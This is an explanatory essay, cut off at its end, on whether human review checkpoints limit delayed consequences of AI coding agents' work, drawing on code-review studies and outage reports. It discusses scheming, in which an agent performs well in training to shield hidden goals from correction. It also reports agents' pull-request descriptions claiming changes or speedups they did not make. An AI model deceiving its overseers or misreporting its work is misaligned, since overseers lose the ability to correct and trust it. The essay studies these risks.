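# Delayed consequences that a checkpoint review of AI agent output cannot see

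## What horizon is a human review checkpoint meant to limit?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out tasks using tools such as a file editor or a command line. The model reads the task, uses a tool, reads the result, and picks its next step, repeating this until it treats the task as finished. People usually review an agent's work before relying on it, and some proposals for keeping more capable agents safe depend heavily on this review, on the theory that an agent which works only briefly before a person checks its output has little opportunity to pursue distant goals. How reassuring this is depends on what the review actually limits.

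### One change to a billing module

Suppose a company charges its customers thirty dollars at the end of each month. Customers who cancel halfway through still pay for the whole month, and they complain. In April an engineer asks a coding agent to charge people who cancel only for the days they used. The agent reads the billing code and adds a function that divides the monthly price by thirty and multiplies by the number of days used. It writes some tests, which pass, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the company's main code. The engineer reads it, agrees that it does what she asked, and approves it. Two weeks later, the company has customers who pay in advance, and it asks a second agent to refund them when they cancel. The second agent finds the first agent's function and calculates the refund as the monthly price minus whatever that function returns.

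An *episode* is one bounded piece of agent work, from receiving a task to handing over the result. Here it runs from the engineer's brief to the pull request. Her review at the end is a *checkpoint*, where a person accepts the result, rejects it or sends it back. The *handoff* is the point where the second agent starts work from the first agent's result. The second agent has no memory of the first one's session, only the merged code and perhaps a note.

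*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, where agents contributed to at least 657 of 786 merged pull requests. Every agent session began with a written brief and ended with a written hand-off. A change could enter the main code only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the required automated check had passed. Once this rule was fully enforced, 263 changes entered the main code, excluding those from automated bots, and 71 of them rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's own account. Manji had made the decision behind some of those approvals and left others to the agent, and no record shows which were which. An approval counts as a human checkpoint only when a person made the decision, so the approval record alone cannot establish that a checkpoint took place.

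*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing most human approvals with automated sign-off based on test coverage, security scans and similar reports. Under this proposal, people would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. Code that charges customers money would plausibly still need human approval.

The end of a session is also not a checkpoint, although the two often coincide. Agents often work in short sessions for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in an engineering post how it clears an agent's context window (the text a model can work from at once) and starts a fresh agent from a structured handoff containing the previous agent's state and next steps. It did this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled. Anthropic's *Scaling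 Managed Agents* adds that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve. In *Long-running Agents*, software engineer Addy Osmani describes agents that pursue one goal across many sessions, possibly for weeks, with each session leaving the workspace clean for the next. Such a system has many handoffs but may have no checkpoints. If the billing agent had passed its notes at midnight to a successor with the standing instruction to raise revenue, and that successor had done the same, the company would in practice have had one long-running agent, even though each session was short.

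### The case for short, reviewed episodes

A month-long project could go to a single agent that works for the month and answers for the result, or to a chain of short episodes with a person between them. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from Ought, the research organisation that built the literature-search assistant Elicit, is an early and clear argument for the second option. It proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that each make sense alone, and having people supervise those directly. It gives two reasons. For tasks that take years, data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get. Where outcomes are available, a system trained on them learns to produce whatever the measurement registers. Nobody can write down "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them" as a measurable target, so developers use stand-ins, and a capable enough system will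 tamper with a stand-in if that is the easier way to satisfy it.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI system proposes the next step. It cares only about the reward the person gives for that proposal, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward. The person judges the step, carries it out, and asks for another. If people can recognise good steps that they could not have invented, the chain may reach a distant goal even though the AI never aimed beyond the reward for its next proposal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system as "a succession of distinct agents", each with a very short horizon.

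Put as an argument, with the assumptions in the open, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Training a model on long tasks, with reward for how they turn out, makes it more likely to acquire aims that reach far ahead. Training on short tasks makes this less likely.
2. People can divide months of work into short episodes whose results make sense one at a time.
3. At the end of each episode a reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one, even where the reviewer could not have produced the good one.
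4. A reviewer who finds something wrong can stop the chain there, before the work has done damage that is hard to undo.
5. Only the accepted result crosses a handoff, so no aim of one agent carries on in the next.

A chain of reviewed episodes can complete a long task while each agent considers outcomes only up to its own checkpoint and mistakes spread no further than that checkpoint.

The conclusion contains two claims, one about what agents aim at, supported by premises 1 and 5, and one about what their work causes by mistake, supported by premises 3 and 4. Someone could accept one claim and doubt the other.

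The support for premise 1 is mostly reasoning. Carlsmith thinks that longer training episodes raise the chance of long-range goals "at least somewhat". The most concrete reason given is that a model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, and so has more of the abilities that a long-range goal would need. Beyond that, Carlsmith admits to relying on a hazy intuition that is hard to justify. Even a month is very short compared with the time spans of the open-ended goals that worry people most, and neither shorter nor month-long episodes directly push a model towards those goals.

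Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), is more worried. Hubinger expects developers to train models on tasks like running a company because such models would be worth a lot of money. Those tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and Hubinger argues that enough of this training would produce coherent agents with long-term goals of their own. Early in 2024 Hubinger put the chance of this path being catastrophic at 20–25%. In late 2025 Hubinger still ranked it as the most concerning of three paths, but said it had hardly begun, since labs had done little training on long tasks in the real world. So neither author had actual cases to cite. The premise seems reasonable to me as a general trend, but it doesn't support a specific number.

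Premise 3 requires the most from people. Carlsmith grants that some tasks may be too hard for anyone to check, that developers may be unable to build systems with only short-term goals even if they try, that others may find it easy to turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one, and that the whole method may lose out to training long-horizon agents directly. Ought conceded something close to the last point, since on any single metric a developer could almost always do better by training the whole system end to end. Carlsmith still judges the chain quite a bit safer than building an AI with a long-range goal, partly because a reviewer who fails would approve plans that look good and do not work, which is a smaller disaster than approving plans optimised for a takeover. In a billing system, though, the reviewer's job is to stop code that looks good and does not work.

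Premise 5 is easier to overlook. The second billing agent starts with no memory of the first, but both may be copies of the same model, and clearing the memory does not remove the dispositions they share from training. Carlsmith counts AI systems having similar aims by default among the more troubling routes to coordinated misbehaviour, because one system then loses little by leaving the job to the next.

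### Three horizons

People who say that short episodes keep an agent's horizon short may mean any of three horizons. The *reward horizon* is how far into the future an action's consequences can still affect the training signal. The *goal horizon* is how far into the future the agent's own goals extend. The *effect horizon* is how long an action continues to have effects, intended or not.

The reward horizon, or what Carlsmith calls the "incentivized episode", is the span over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If the model's developer trains it on tasks like the April fix and gives the reward when a reviewer approves, the approval ends this horizon, and nothing that happens in May can change the reward for April's work. This holds only if approval is the last thing that feeds into training. If the company merely uses a finished model, the engineer's review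 has no effect on the reward horizon, because the developer set it earlier and elsewhere.

The goal horizon, or how far ahead an agent's goals extend, need not match the period that training rewards cover. An agent has a goal, in the sense used here, if treating it as pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour well, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Carlsmith imagines a model that training rewards for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and the reward does not distinguish these goals as long as they lead to the same behaviour in training. Evolution offers a loose parallel. It has run for a few billion years and could never have selected for concern about the next trillion, yet some people have that concern.

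Training can also discourage distant aims, but only when pursuing them lowers the reward now. A model that spent its five minutes on a maths problem writing an appeal for someone to solve it next century would score badly, and training would push against whatever produced the appeal. The agent that fixed the billing code may have aimed at getting approval, at correct invoices for years to come, or at something unrelated to billing, and the engineer could have reviewed the same code in each case.

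Safety researchers worry about the last of these because an agent that wants something later can have a reason to behave well now. If it expects its developers to change its goals when it performs poorly in training, it can protect those goals by performing well until it has more freedom to act on them. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and his personal estimate is that it has about a 25% chance of occurring in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Whatever the actual chance, good work done for this reason passes review just as other good work does.

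In the billing example, the engineer's approval ended an episode but did not shorten the effect horizon, which runs at least to the end of May. Because May has thirty-one days, a customer who cancels on May 31 owes thirty-one dollars for a month that costs thirty, and a customer who paid in advance receives a refund of minus one dollar. The tests and the review both took place in April, when dividing by thirty gave the right answer, so the first agent's change carried a latent bug (a defect in accepted code that shows no failure until some condition triggers it). The second agent's refund feature extended the mistake to a new group of customers, and it too could have passed a checkpoint in April. Neither agent was trying to produce wrong invoices, and no training signal rewarded producing them.

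An agent's goal horizon can be too short. As Carlsmith points out, a developer who trains a model to refuse help with building a bomb wants the refusal to hold even if the bomb would go off in ten years. Similarly, a company wants its billing agent to care whether the invoices are right in May, and an agent that cares about nothing past the approval has no reason of its own to think about thirty-one-day months. Carlsmith's answer is that people can watch for distant harms themselves, by reasoning about what an agent's proposals would lead to. That may well be safer, but it leaves the whole effect horizon to the reviewer, who has to work out the consequences from the change in front of her.

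## Why can a reviewer miss an effect that appears later?

When the engineer approved the April billing change, she had to judge what the code would do from the diff (the lines the agent added and removed), the agent's description of its work, and a set of passing tests. She could miss a delayed consequence, an effect that appears only after the checkpoint, for four reasons. How much extra care would help depends on which reason applies.

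### Four causes

Sometimes the defect is already visible in the code during the review, but the reviewer does not notice it. For example, the agent might count the days a customer owes for by subtracting the first of the month from the cancellation date. Someone who cancels on April 10 would then pay for nine days instead of ten. If the agent's tests also treat nine as correct, they pass, and the company may learn of the mistake only in June, when its accountant asks why income from cancellations is too low.

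A reviewer can catch this with more effort, since working through one customer's case by hand would reveal the missing day. GitHub's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, by Andrea Griffiths, sets out a ten-minute review routine, with three minutes for following the most important piece of logic from input to output and checking boundary values such as zero, the maximum and an empty input. Griffiths thinks reviewers need the routine because agents' code tends to look complete, which makes it easy to approve.

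A defect can also be in the diff but cause no error until a particular condition, its trigger, occurs. The division by thirty is one example, and the engineer finds it within a minute if she thinks to test the date May 31. Other triggers are much harder to produce deliberately. One of Griffiths's examples is a race condition, where two operations access the same record at nearly the same moment and the result depends on which finishes first. It may appear only under the load of many real users. Extra effort catches such defects only if someone can think of the trigger and reproduce it before approving.

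Other effects lie outside the material she sees. Say the company forecasts its income with a separate program that multiplies the number of customers by thirty dollars. Once people who cancel pay less, the forecast will be too high, and nothing in the diff refers to that program. She could find it by searching the company's code, if she has access and thinks to look, but that search would miss a forecast kept in a spreadsheet on the accountant's laptop. Changes to dependencies and permissions often have effects like this too, because they act on systems the diff barely mentions. Griffiths describes a milder version, in which an agent writes a helper function that already exists elsewhere under another name, and recommends a quick search of the repository for every new helper.

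The agent's description can further narrow the reviewer's view. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) categorizes cases where the description and the code disagreed. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. The reviewer can find the omitted changes by reading the whole diff.

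The refunds are the hardest case because there was nothing to find at the first review. Nobody had yet decided to offer refunds, or to calculate them from this function's result. If the later agent had written its own calculation, the April function would never have affected refunds. Even a reviewer with unlimited time could only have forecast what people would build on the code. Carlsmith suggests that people watch for distant harms by thinking through where a proposal leads, but this has the same limit.

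The reviewer can still guard against some later problems without predicting them. If she had asked for a function that never charges more than the monthly price, the customer who cancels on May 31 would pay thirty dollars and the prepaid customer would get a refund of zero, no matter who used the function later or why.

### What reviewers tend to notice

Research on code review is mostly relevant to the first cause, visible defects that nobody notices, and most of it concerns code that people wrote. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the findings from nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 student sessions for a course. The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students 371. Mäntylä and Lassenius called a defect functional if it could make the program fail when it ran,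 and an evolvability defect if it made the code more error-prone or harder to understand, modify or extend. In both groups, more than 70% of the findings concerned evolvability. Functional defects made up about 20% at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms.

A later study, *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, reports a similar ratio, 75 to 25, across more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), Czerwonka and colleagues found that only 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than the developers expected and did more to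 spread knowledge around the team. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) puts the share of comments about security at roughly 1%.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* offers a plausible reason. A reviewer can often comment on a name or a confusing passage from the diff alone, but finding a functional defect requires understanding the whole change and how the program will behave.

These figures count only the defects reviewers found, so they don't directly show how many they missed. In the 2009 study, developers had tested their code before the review, which would have removed many functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite an older estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, and note that in experiments comparing review with testing, neither is consistently better. According to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*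 (2025), Thongtanunam and colleagues found that reviews of defective files often discussed maintainability rather than function. This suggests that reviewers focused on the wrong things, although it doesn't give a miss rate.

The 75% also has a more favourable reading. An evolvability defect has delayed consequences, since it makes work harder for whoever changes the code next. So reviewers do catch one kind of later effect quite often, the kind caused by code that is already awkward to read.

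In their 2009 study, Mäntylä and Lassenius found no defects of the kind they called support, such as using the wrong version of an external library, and thought a reviewer was very unlikely to spot one by reading code. They also found no timing defects, but the code under review did not run operations in parallel, so that result is not evidence about whether reviewers can catch race conditions. The company's reviewers sometimes raised problems in code that was not up for review, so people who know a system can at least occasionally notice problems outside the diff.

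In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users, a rough sign of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents. By their count, a person took part in the recorded review of roughly 16% of all the pull requests, and some of that participation was instructions to an agent or a short "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

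In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the humans'. However, people reviewed 6% of the agents' changes without any AI reviewer, compared with 17% of the humans'. Someone may still have read a change that has no recorded review, since a developer who works alone with an agent may read the code on her own machine and merge it without comment.

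Other studies differ on how thorough the reviews are. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes work by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request received no review comments on lines of code, whether an agent or a person had written it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who found across 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from an AI. Both could be true if most changes get no line comments and a minority lead to long exchanges. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one estimate that 14% of reviews are shallow.

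An AI reviewer makes extra review easy to add, which should help catch visible defects, though not necessarily the ones a person would raise. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that four automated tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than human reviewers did. If the tool reads the same diff on the same day as a human reviewer, it also has the same trouble judging how the change will affect a forecasting program it cannot see or a refund feature that does not exist yet.

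### How long a dormant bug can wait

A simple model shows why a short trial tells a reviewer so little about bugs that need a trigger. The numbers in it are illustrative, not measurements of any real system. Suppose a change contains ten latent bugs, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of meeting its trigger. A bug stays quiet for one day with probability 0.99, and for *t* days in a row with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *t* times. The average number of bugs that have surfaced by day *t* is therefore

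10 × (1 − 0.99^*t*).

After a two-day trial that comes to 0.2. After 90 days it is about 6, and after a year about 9.7.

The trial will most likely reveal no bugs. Ten bugs over two days have twenty chances to be triggered, each with a probability of 1%, so the probability that none is triggered is 0.99^20, or 82%. If the engineer initially thought the change was equally likely to have ten latent bugs or none, a clean trial should lower her estimate for ten only from 50% to about 45%.

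Reading the code more carefully reduces the number of bugs at the start, but it doesn't make the remaining ones appear sooner. A heavier trial can do that for some of them. Two days at ten times the normal traffic would reveal about 1.8 bugs, if traffic triggers them. More traffic would not speed up a bug that depends on the date being May 31, though a tester can set the clock forward.

Real bugs have different trigger rates, which makes the wait longer. For example, five of the ten bugs could have a rate of 1.9% a day and the other five a rate of 0.1%, which keeps the average at 1%.

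| Time since approval | Bugs surfaced, all at 1% a day | Bugs surfaced, five at 1.9% and five at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 365 days | 9.7 | 6.5 |

The two mixtures look the same during the trial, but a year later nearly all the bugs with equal rates have surfaced, while three or four of those with unequal rates have not. People find and fix the frequently triggered bugs early, so the remaining ones are mostly rare, and failures become less frequent even though the code is not close to bug-free. The chance that a bug survives *t* days, (1 − *p*)^*t*, is a convex function of its daily rate *p*, so averaging it over different rates gives a larger number than putting the average rate into the formula.

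Some faults are rare because two things must happen together to trigger them. Google Cloud (2026) described such a fault after a power failure at one of its London-region data centres on 20 October 2026. Two supply lines, A and B, fed the building, and engineers had disconnected line B for repairs. When line A failed, the controller did not start the backup generators because it checked line B's voltage at a point before the disconnected switch, where the line was still live. The batteries ran out within minutes. With invented figures, if one line is out for repair one day in a hundred and the other fails independently one day in a thousand, both happen on the same day about once in 270 years.

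The model assumes that each bug surfaces at a constant rate and independently of the others. Either assumption may be false, and only measurement can show how long defects survive in real agent-written code. A bug can also have no chance of surfacing for weeks and then become certain to surface everywhere at once, as happened at Google in June 2025.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Each request to these services passes through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer is allowed to make it and has not exceeded a quota. The program runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. The following sequence comes from Google's full incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprinted for Ventrata's affected customers.

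On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. The new code did not handle errors properly, so missing data would crash the whole program. Google released it region by region to catch faults in one place before they reached the next. The release went through without trouble because the faulty code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout.

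Two weeks later, on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database tables. Google keeps quota rules consistent worldwide, so its systems copied the new data to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the May code for the first time, and crashed. When it restarted, it read the same fields and crashed again.

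Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had shipped the feature with an emergency off switch, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large region us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

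Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) preserves the shorter preliminary account that Google published late on the night of the outage, with the time of each update. The account dates the incident from 10:49 to 13:49 and attributes it to "an invalid automated quota update". That update was only the trigger, and the full report the next day lists the May code as a cause. A reader who stopped at the preliminary account would have looked for the mistake in that morning's work and missed the defect that had been in place since May.

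Google does not mention AI in either account or say who or what wrote the May code. "Automated" describes how the quota update reached the system, and many automated updates involve no AI model. There is no evidence here that AI had any part in the outage. The case is useful only because a latent bug behaves the same way whoever wrote it.

Several of the four causes combined here. The error handling was already missing from the code Google released in May, so a reviewer could have asked what happens when a policy field is blank, and a test with one blank field should have crashed the program immediately. Google does not describe the review the code received. The instant worldwide copying happened in a different part of the system, which a reviewer reading only the new feature might not have considered. The blank policy entry did not reach the tables until 12 June.

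More effort in May could have produced a program that survived that entry, though it could not have revealed when the entry would arrive or what it would contain. Google now plans repairs of that kind, including making Service Control keep serving requests when one of its checks fails and spreading global data in steps, with time to detect problems. Google also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off by default and lets engineers turn it on for a few projects at a time. It believes a flag would have let it catch this fault before customers were affected.

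## How long do defects last in agent-written code that passed review?

Google's faulty quota code was in production for two weeks before anything triggered it. To learn how long defects in agent-written code usually go before doing harm, a researcher would ideally find every defect in changes that agents and people made to the same projects and note the day each first did harm. But a defect that has done no harm yet leaves no record, so researchers instead count warnings from code-checking tools, reverts (later changes that undo an accepted one), follow-up fixes, and edits to the lines an agent wrote.

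Most of the studies start from code that a project accepted, which may not have been reviewed by a person. Most also draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub, mostly between December 2024 and July 2025. Duma and colleagues found that most such pull requests have no recorded review.

### Warnings that stay in the code

The largest study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), gathered about 302,600 commits, or saved sets of code changes, from 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It kept only commits whose metadata named one of five AI assistants as author or co-author. The researchers ran static analysis, which inspects code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed to the commit any warning that appeared only afterwards and was on a line the commit had changed. They then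 searched the project's latest version for the same warning, matching the rule and the surrounding code.

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues, all from 9.1% of the commits. Code smells, which are patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it, made up 89.3% of the issues. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. Of the 464,900 issues they could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

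| Time since the commit | Issues traced | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still present doesn't fall from each row to the next, as it would if projects removed issues at a steady pace. Perhaps developers clear most warnings within weeks and rarely return to the rest. But the rows describe different commits, not one group followed over time. An issue also counts as gone when someone deletes or rewrites the file for an unrelated reason. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, so some issues may have disappeared because nobody merged their branch, in which case those issues never passed a checkpoint.

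How long a defect lasts varies widely. In the project ArchiveBox, an AI commit added code that silently ignored every error when loading a file, and someone fixed it within hours. In Firecrawl, the coding agent Devin used an undefined variable, "cache", in a function, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed it after 42 days. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, added a web request with no time limit, which can leave the program waiting forever if the other server does not answer. The defect was still there when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

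The assistants also fixed existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. Some of the security issues were not yet exploitable. In one project, GitHub Copilot wrote a call that passed a fixed command to the system shell. The call becomes dangerous only if a later change lets user input reach that command, so a reviewer who checked only for attacks that already worked would have found none.

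Static analysis tools could detect every one of these issues on the day of the commit. Nobody caught Firecrawl's missing variable then, and the 42 days measure how long people took to deal with it. The tools can miss defects that matter here, such as the billing function that divides by thirty, which would probably pass without a warning because it defines its variables and breaks no rule. An unused variable, which they do flag, can stay in a program for ten years without causing a failure. The 22.7% combines all three kinds of issue, so it mostly describes smells.

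The measurement is also noisy. When two of the researchers checked a sample of issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms, and the automatic label for whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues also chose not to compare the AI commits with human ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace and a supposedly human group might contain a lot of AI code. Without that comparison, 22.7% could be better or worse than the rate for human-written code, though they cite earlier work by Tufano and colleagues in which smells in human-written code also lasted a long time.

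In a smaller study, *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents fixed bugs in Python projects. They ran the analysis tool SonarQube on the code before and after each merge. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 89% were smells, the same share as in the larger study. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of them its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which in Python can stop the program when the call runs.

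A merge therefore does not show that the code is clean, even when the change was meant to fix something. Most of the differences between agents disappeared once the researchers divided by the number of lines changed. They did not compare the agents with people. They also did not follow the code after the merge, so their figures cover the defects that got past acceptance but not how long those defects lasted.

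### Changes that people undo or repair

Reverts indicate real problems more directly than warnings do, because someone had to decide that a change was bad enough to remove. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests opened by five agents and 4,027 opened by people. The human pull requests came from the same months, in 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. For each merged change, Kraishan checked the next 90 days of commits to the file it had altered most, and recorded a revert if a commit message appeared to describe one.

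The results differ more between agents than between agents and people. Kraishan found that 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex were reverted, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents did not differ reliably from people. Kraishan concludes that the feared debt has not appeared on these measures within this window.

Kraishan searched the added lines of pull requests for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. This is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that assistants introduce more security issues than they fix, because an assistant can do that and still introduce fewer than a person would.

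The revert rates need more caution than the word "matched" suggests. The 810 shared projects contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, but the Codex rate covers 17,756 merged ones. At least 8,000 of those therefore came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, where people may revert less often for reasons unrelated to code quality. Developers also choose which agent gets which task, and an agent that receives easier work will look better.

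Finding reverts by reading commit messages misses bad functions that developers rewrite without a revert, and it may count a revert of somebody else's change to the same busy file against the agent. People also have to notice a problem before they can undo it. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records, the lowest share of any agent, so its low revert rate could be due to good code or to few people looking at it.

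Some failures trigger no error, so nobody has a reason to look for them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes in which agents had claimed to make a program faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The maintainers of a program that is as slow as before, or a little slower, may go on believing the pull request's description.

Counting follow-up fixes gives agents a worse result. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and searched the next 30 days for fixes that touched any of the same files. They counted a fix only if it repaired a problem that the original pull request had introduced. Two of the researchers made this judgment for a sample, and a language model then made it for the rest. On a second sample, a researcher agreed with 90% of the model's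 positive judgments.

Over the period for which both groups had data, 3.68% of the agents' merges needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the agents' odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times the human odds (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The odds are the chance of a fix divided by the chance of none, which for rare events is close to the chance itself. Because this comparison is within projects, it is stronger evidence than the revert rates on whether agents and people differ, but it still can't show whether the difference comes from worse code or harder tasks.

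The two studies even rank the agents differently.

| Author of the change | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fixes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the fewest reverts but the most fixes, while Devin has the most reverts and a middling number of fixes, so the choice between them depends on which column a reader uses. The human figure for fixes covers a slightly shorter period than the agents' figures, and the Claude Code figure is based on 63 pull requests, but the change in order for Codex and Devin does not depend on either.

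Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days did so in the first week, and the gap between agents and people appeared on the first day. This suggests that defects were found quickly, or that the work was unfinished when it merged. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% were opened by the same agent that made the change. An agent that splits one job over several pull requests may open a "fix" the next day for work that a person would have included in the first pull request.

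*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) offers some support for this. It compares 20 of Devin's changes to its own code with the original pull requests, and 14 of them continued the same feature or a series of similar tasks. The sample is small and includes changes of every kind, so it cannot show how many of the verified fixes continued unfinished work.

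### Lines that last longer

A third way to measure durability is to follow each line until somebody changes or deletes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 AIDev projects, each for at least five months. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's by the end of 2025. The rates were almost the same in the first two weeks and diverged later. Taken alone, these results suggest that agent code holds up at least as well as human code.

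Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the same lines to test how much that result depended on their method. They varied choices such as whether to count lines or blocks of lines, compare code within one project or across all of them, and treat lines in the same project as independent. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, there was no difference in 19, and people changed agent code sooner in one. Copilot accounts for most of this advantage.

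For Devin, 40 of 44 analyses showed no difference between its code and people's. This is only weak reassurance, because just 31 projects contained both, and the comparison within those projects could detect only differences of about threefold or larger, in either direction. Rahman and colleagues also re-ran approximations of five published designs on their own data, including those of Kraishan and of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and found that changing a single choice altered the result of each.

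People edit code to add features as well as to fix defects, so a line that changes often was not necessarily defective. Rahman and colleagues therefore used language models to classify the reasons for the changes, and corrected for the models' mistakes using human labels. About 24% of the commits that changed agent code fixed a defect, as did about 24% of those that changed human code. Simple keyword rules had given higher shares for both and had suggested that people change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but the language-model classification did not confirm that difference.

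Long survival can be misleading for latent bugs. The line that divides by thirty would count as durable until someone complained about an invoice. A study that follows lines records the day of the repair but misses defects nobody has found, so code with many undiscovered bugs can have the same survival curve as code with none.

### Flat revert rates at one firm

Open-source projects often have one or two maintainers and no customers to report failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, covers a commercial software company, with data on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-created work.

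Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests meant to undo an earlier change declined slightly, although one might expect it to rise if the missing human reviews had been stopping many serious defects.

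This is probably the most encouraging result in the field evidence, and it covers newer models than the AIDev studies. But He and colleagues counted pull requests that reverted earlier changes, so their result doesn't show how many AI pull requests were later reverted. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, which is about who writes reverts rather than whose work fails.

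When a firm merges more pull requests each month, the share it reverts can hide defects, especially slow ones. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 pull requests in January and 2,000 in April, and in April it reverts 20 of the January ones. Those reverts are 2% of January's pull requests but only 1% of April's. The longer a defect takes to surface, the more the firm has grown and the smaller the revert share looks. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution, and at their company the monthly volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

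They also checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project after merging an AI-labelled change, and found no significant difference after 7 or 14 days. They describe merge, revert and fix rates as short-term proxies that miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the results do not rule out a slow decline.

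### Why a 90-day window cannot settle it

Ninety days is long enough to reveal a bug that ordinary use triggers every few weeks, but it is short for the rarer bugs in the trigger-rate model, which each have a 0.1% chance of surfacing on any given day. A revert study would do badly at finding these bugs, as an invented example shows.

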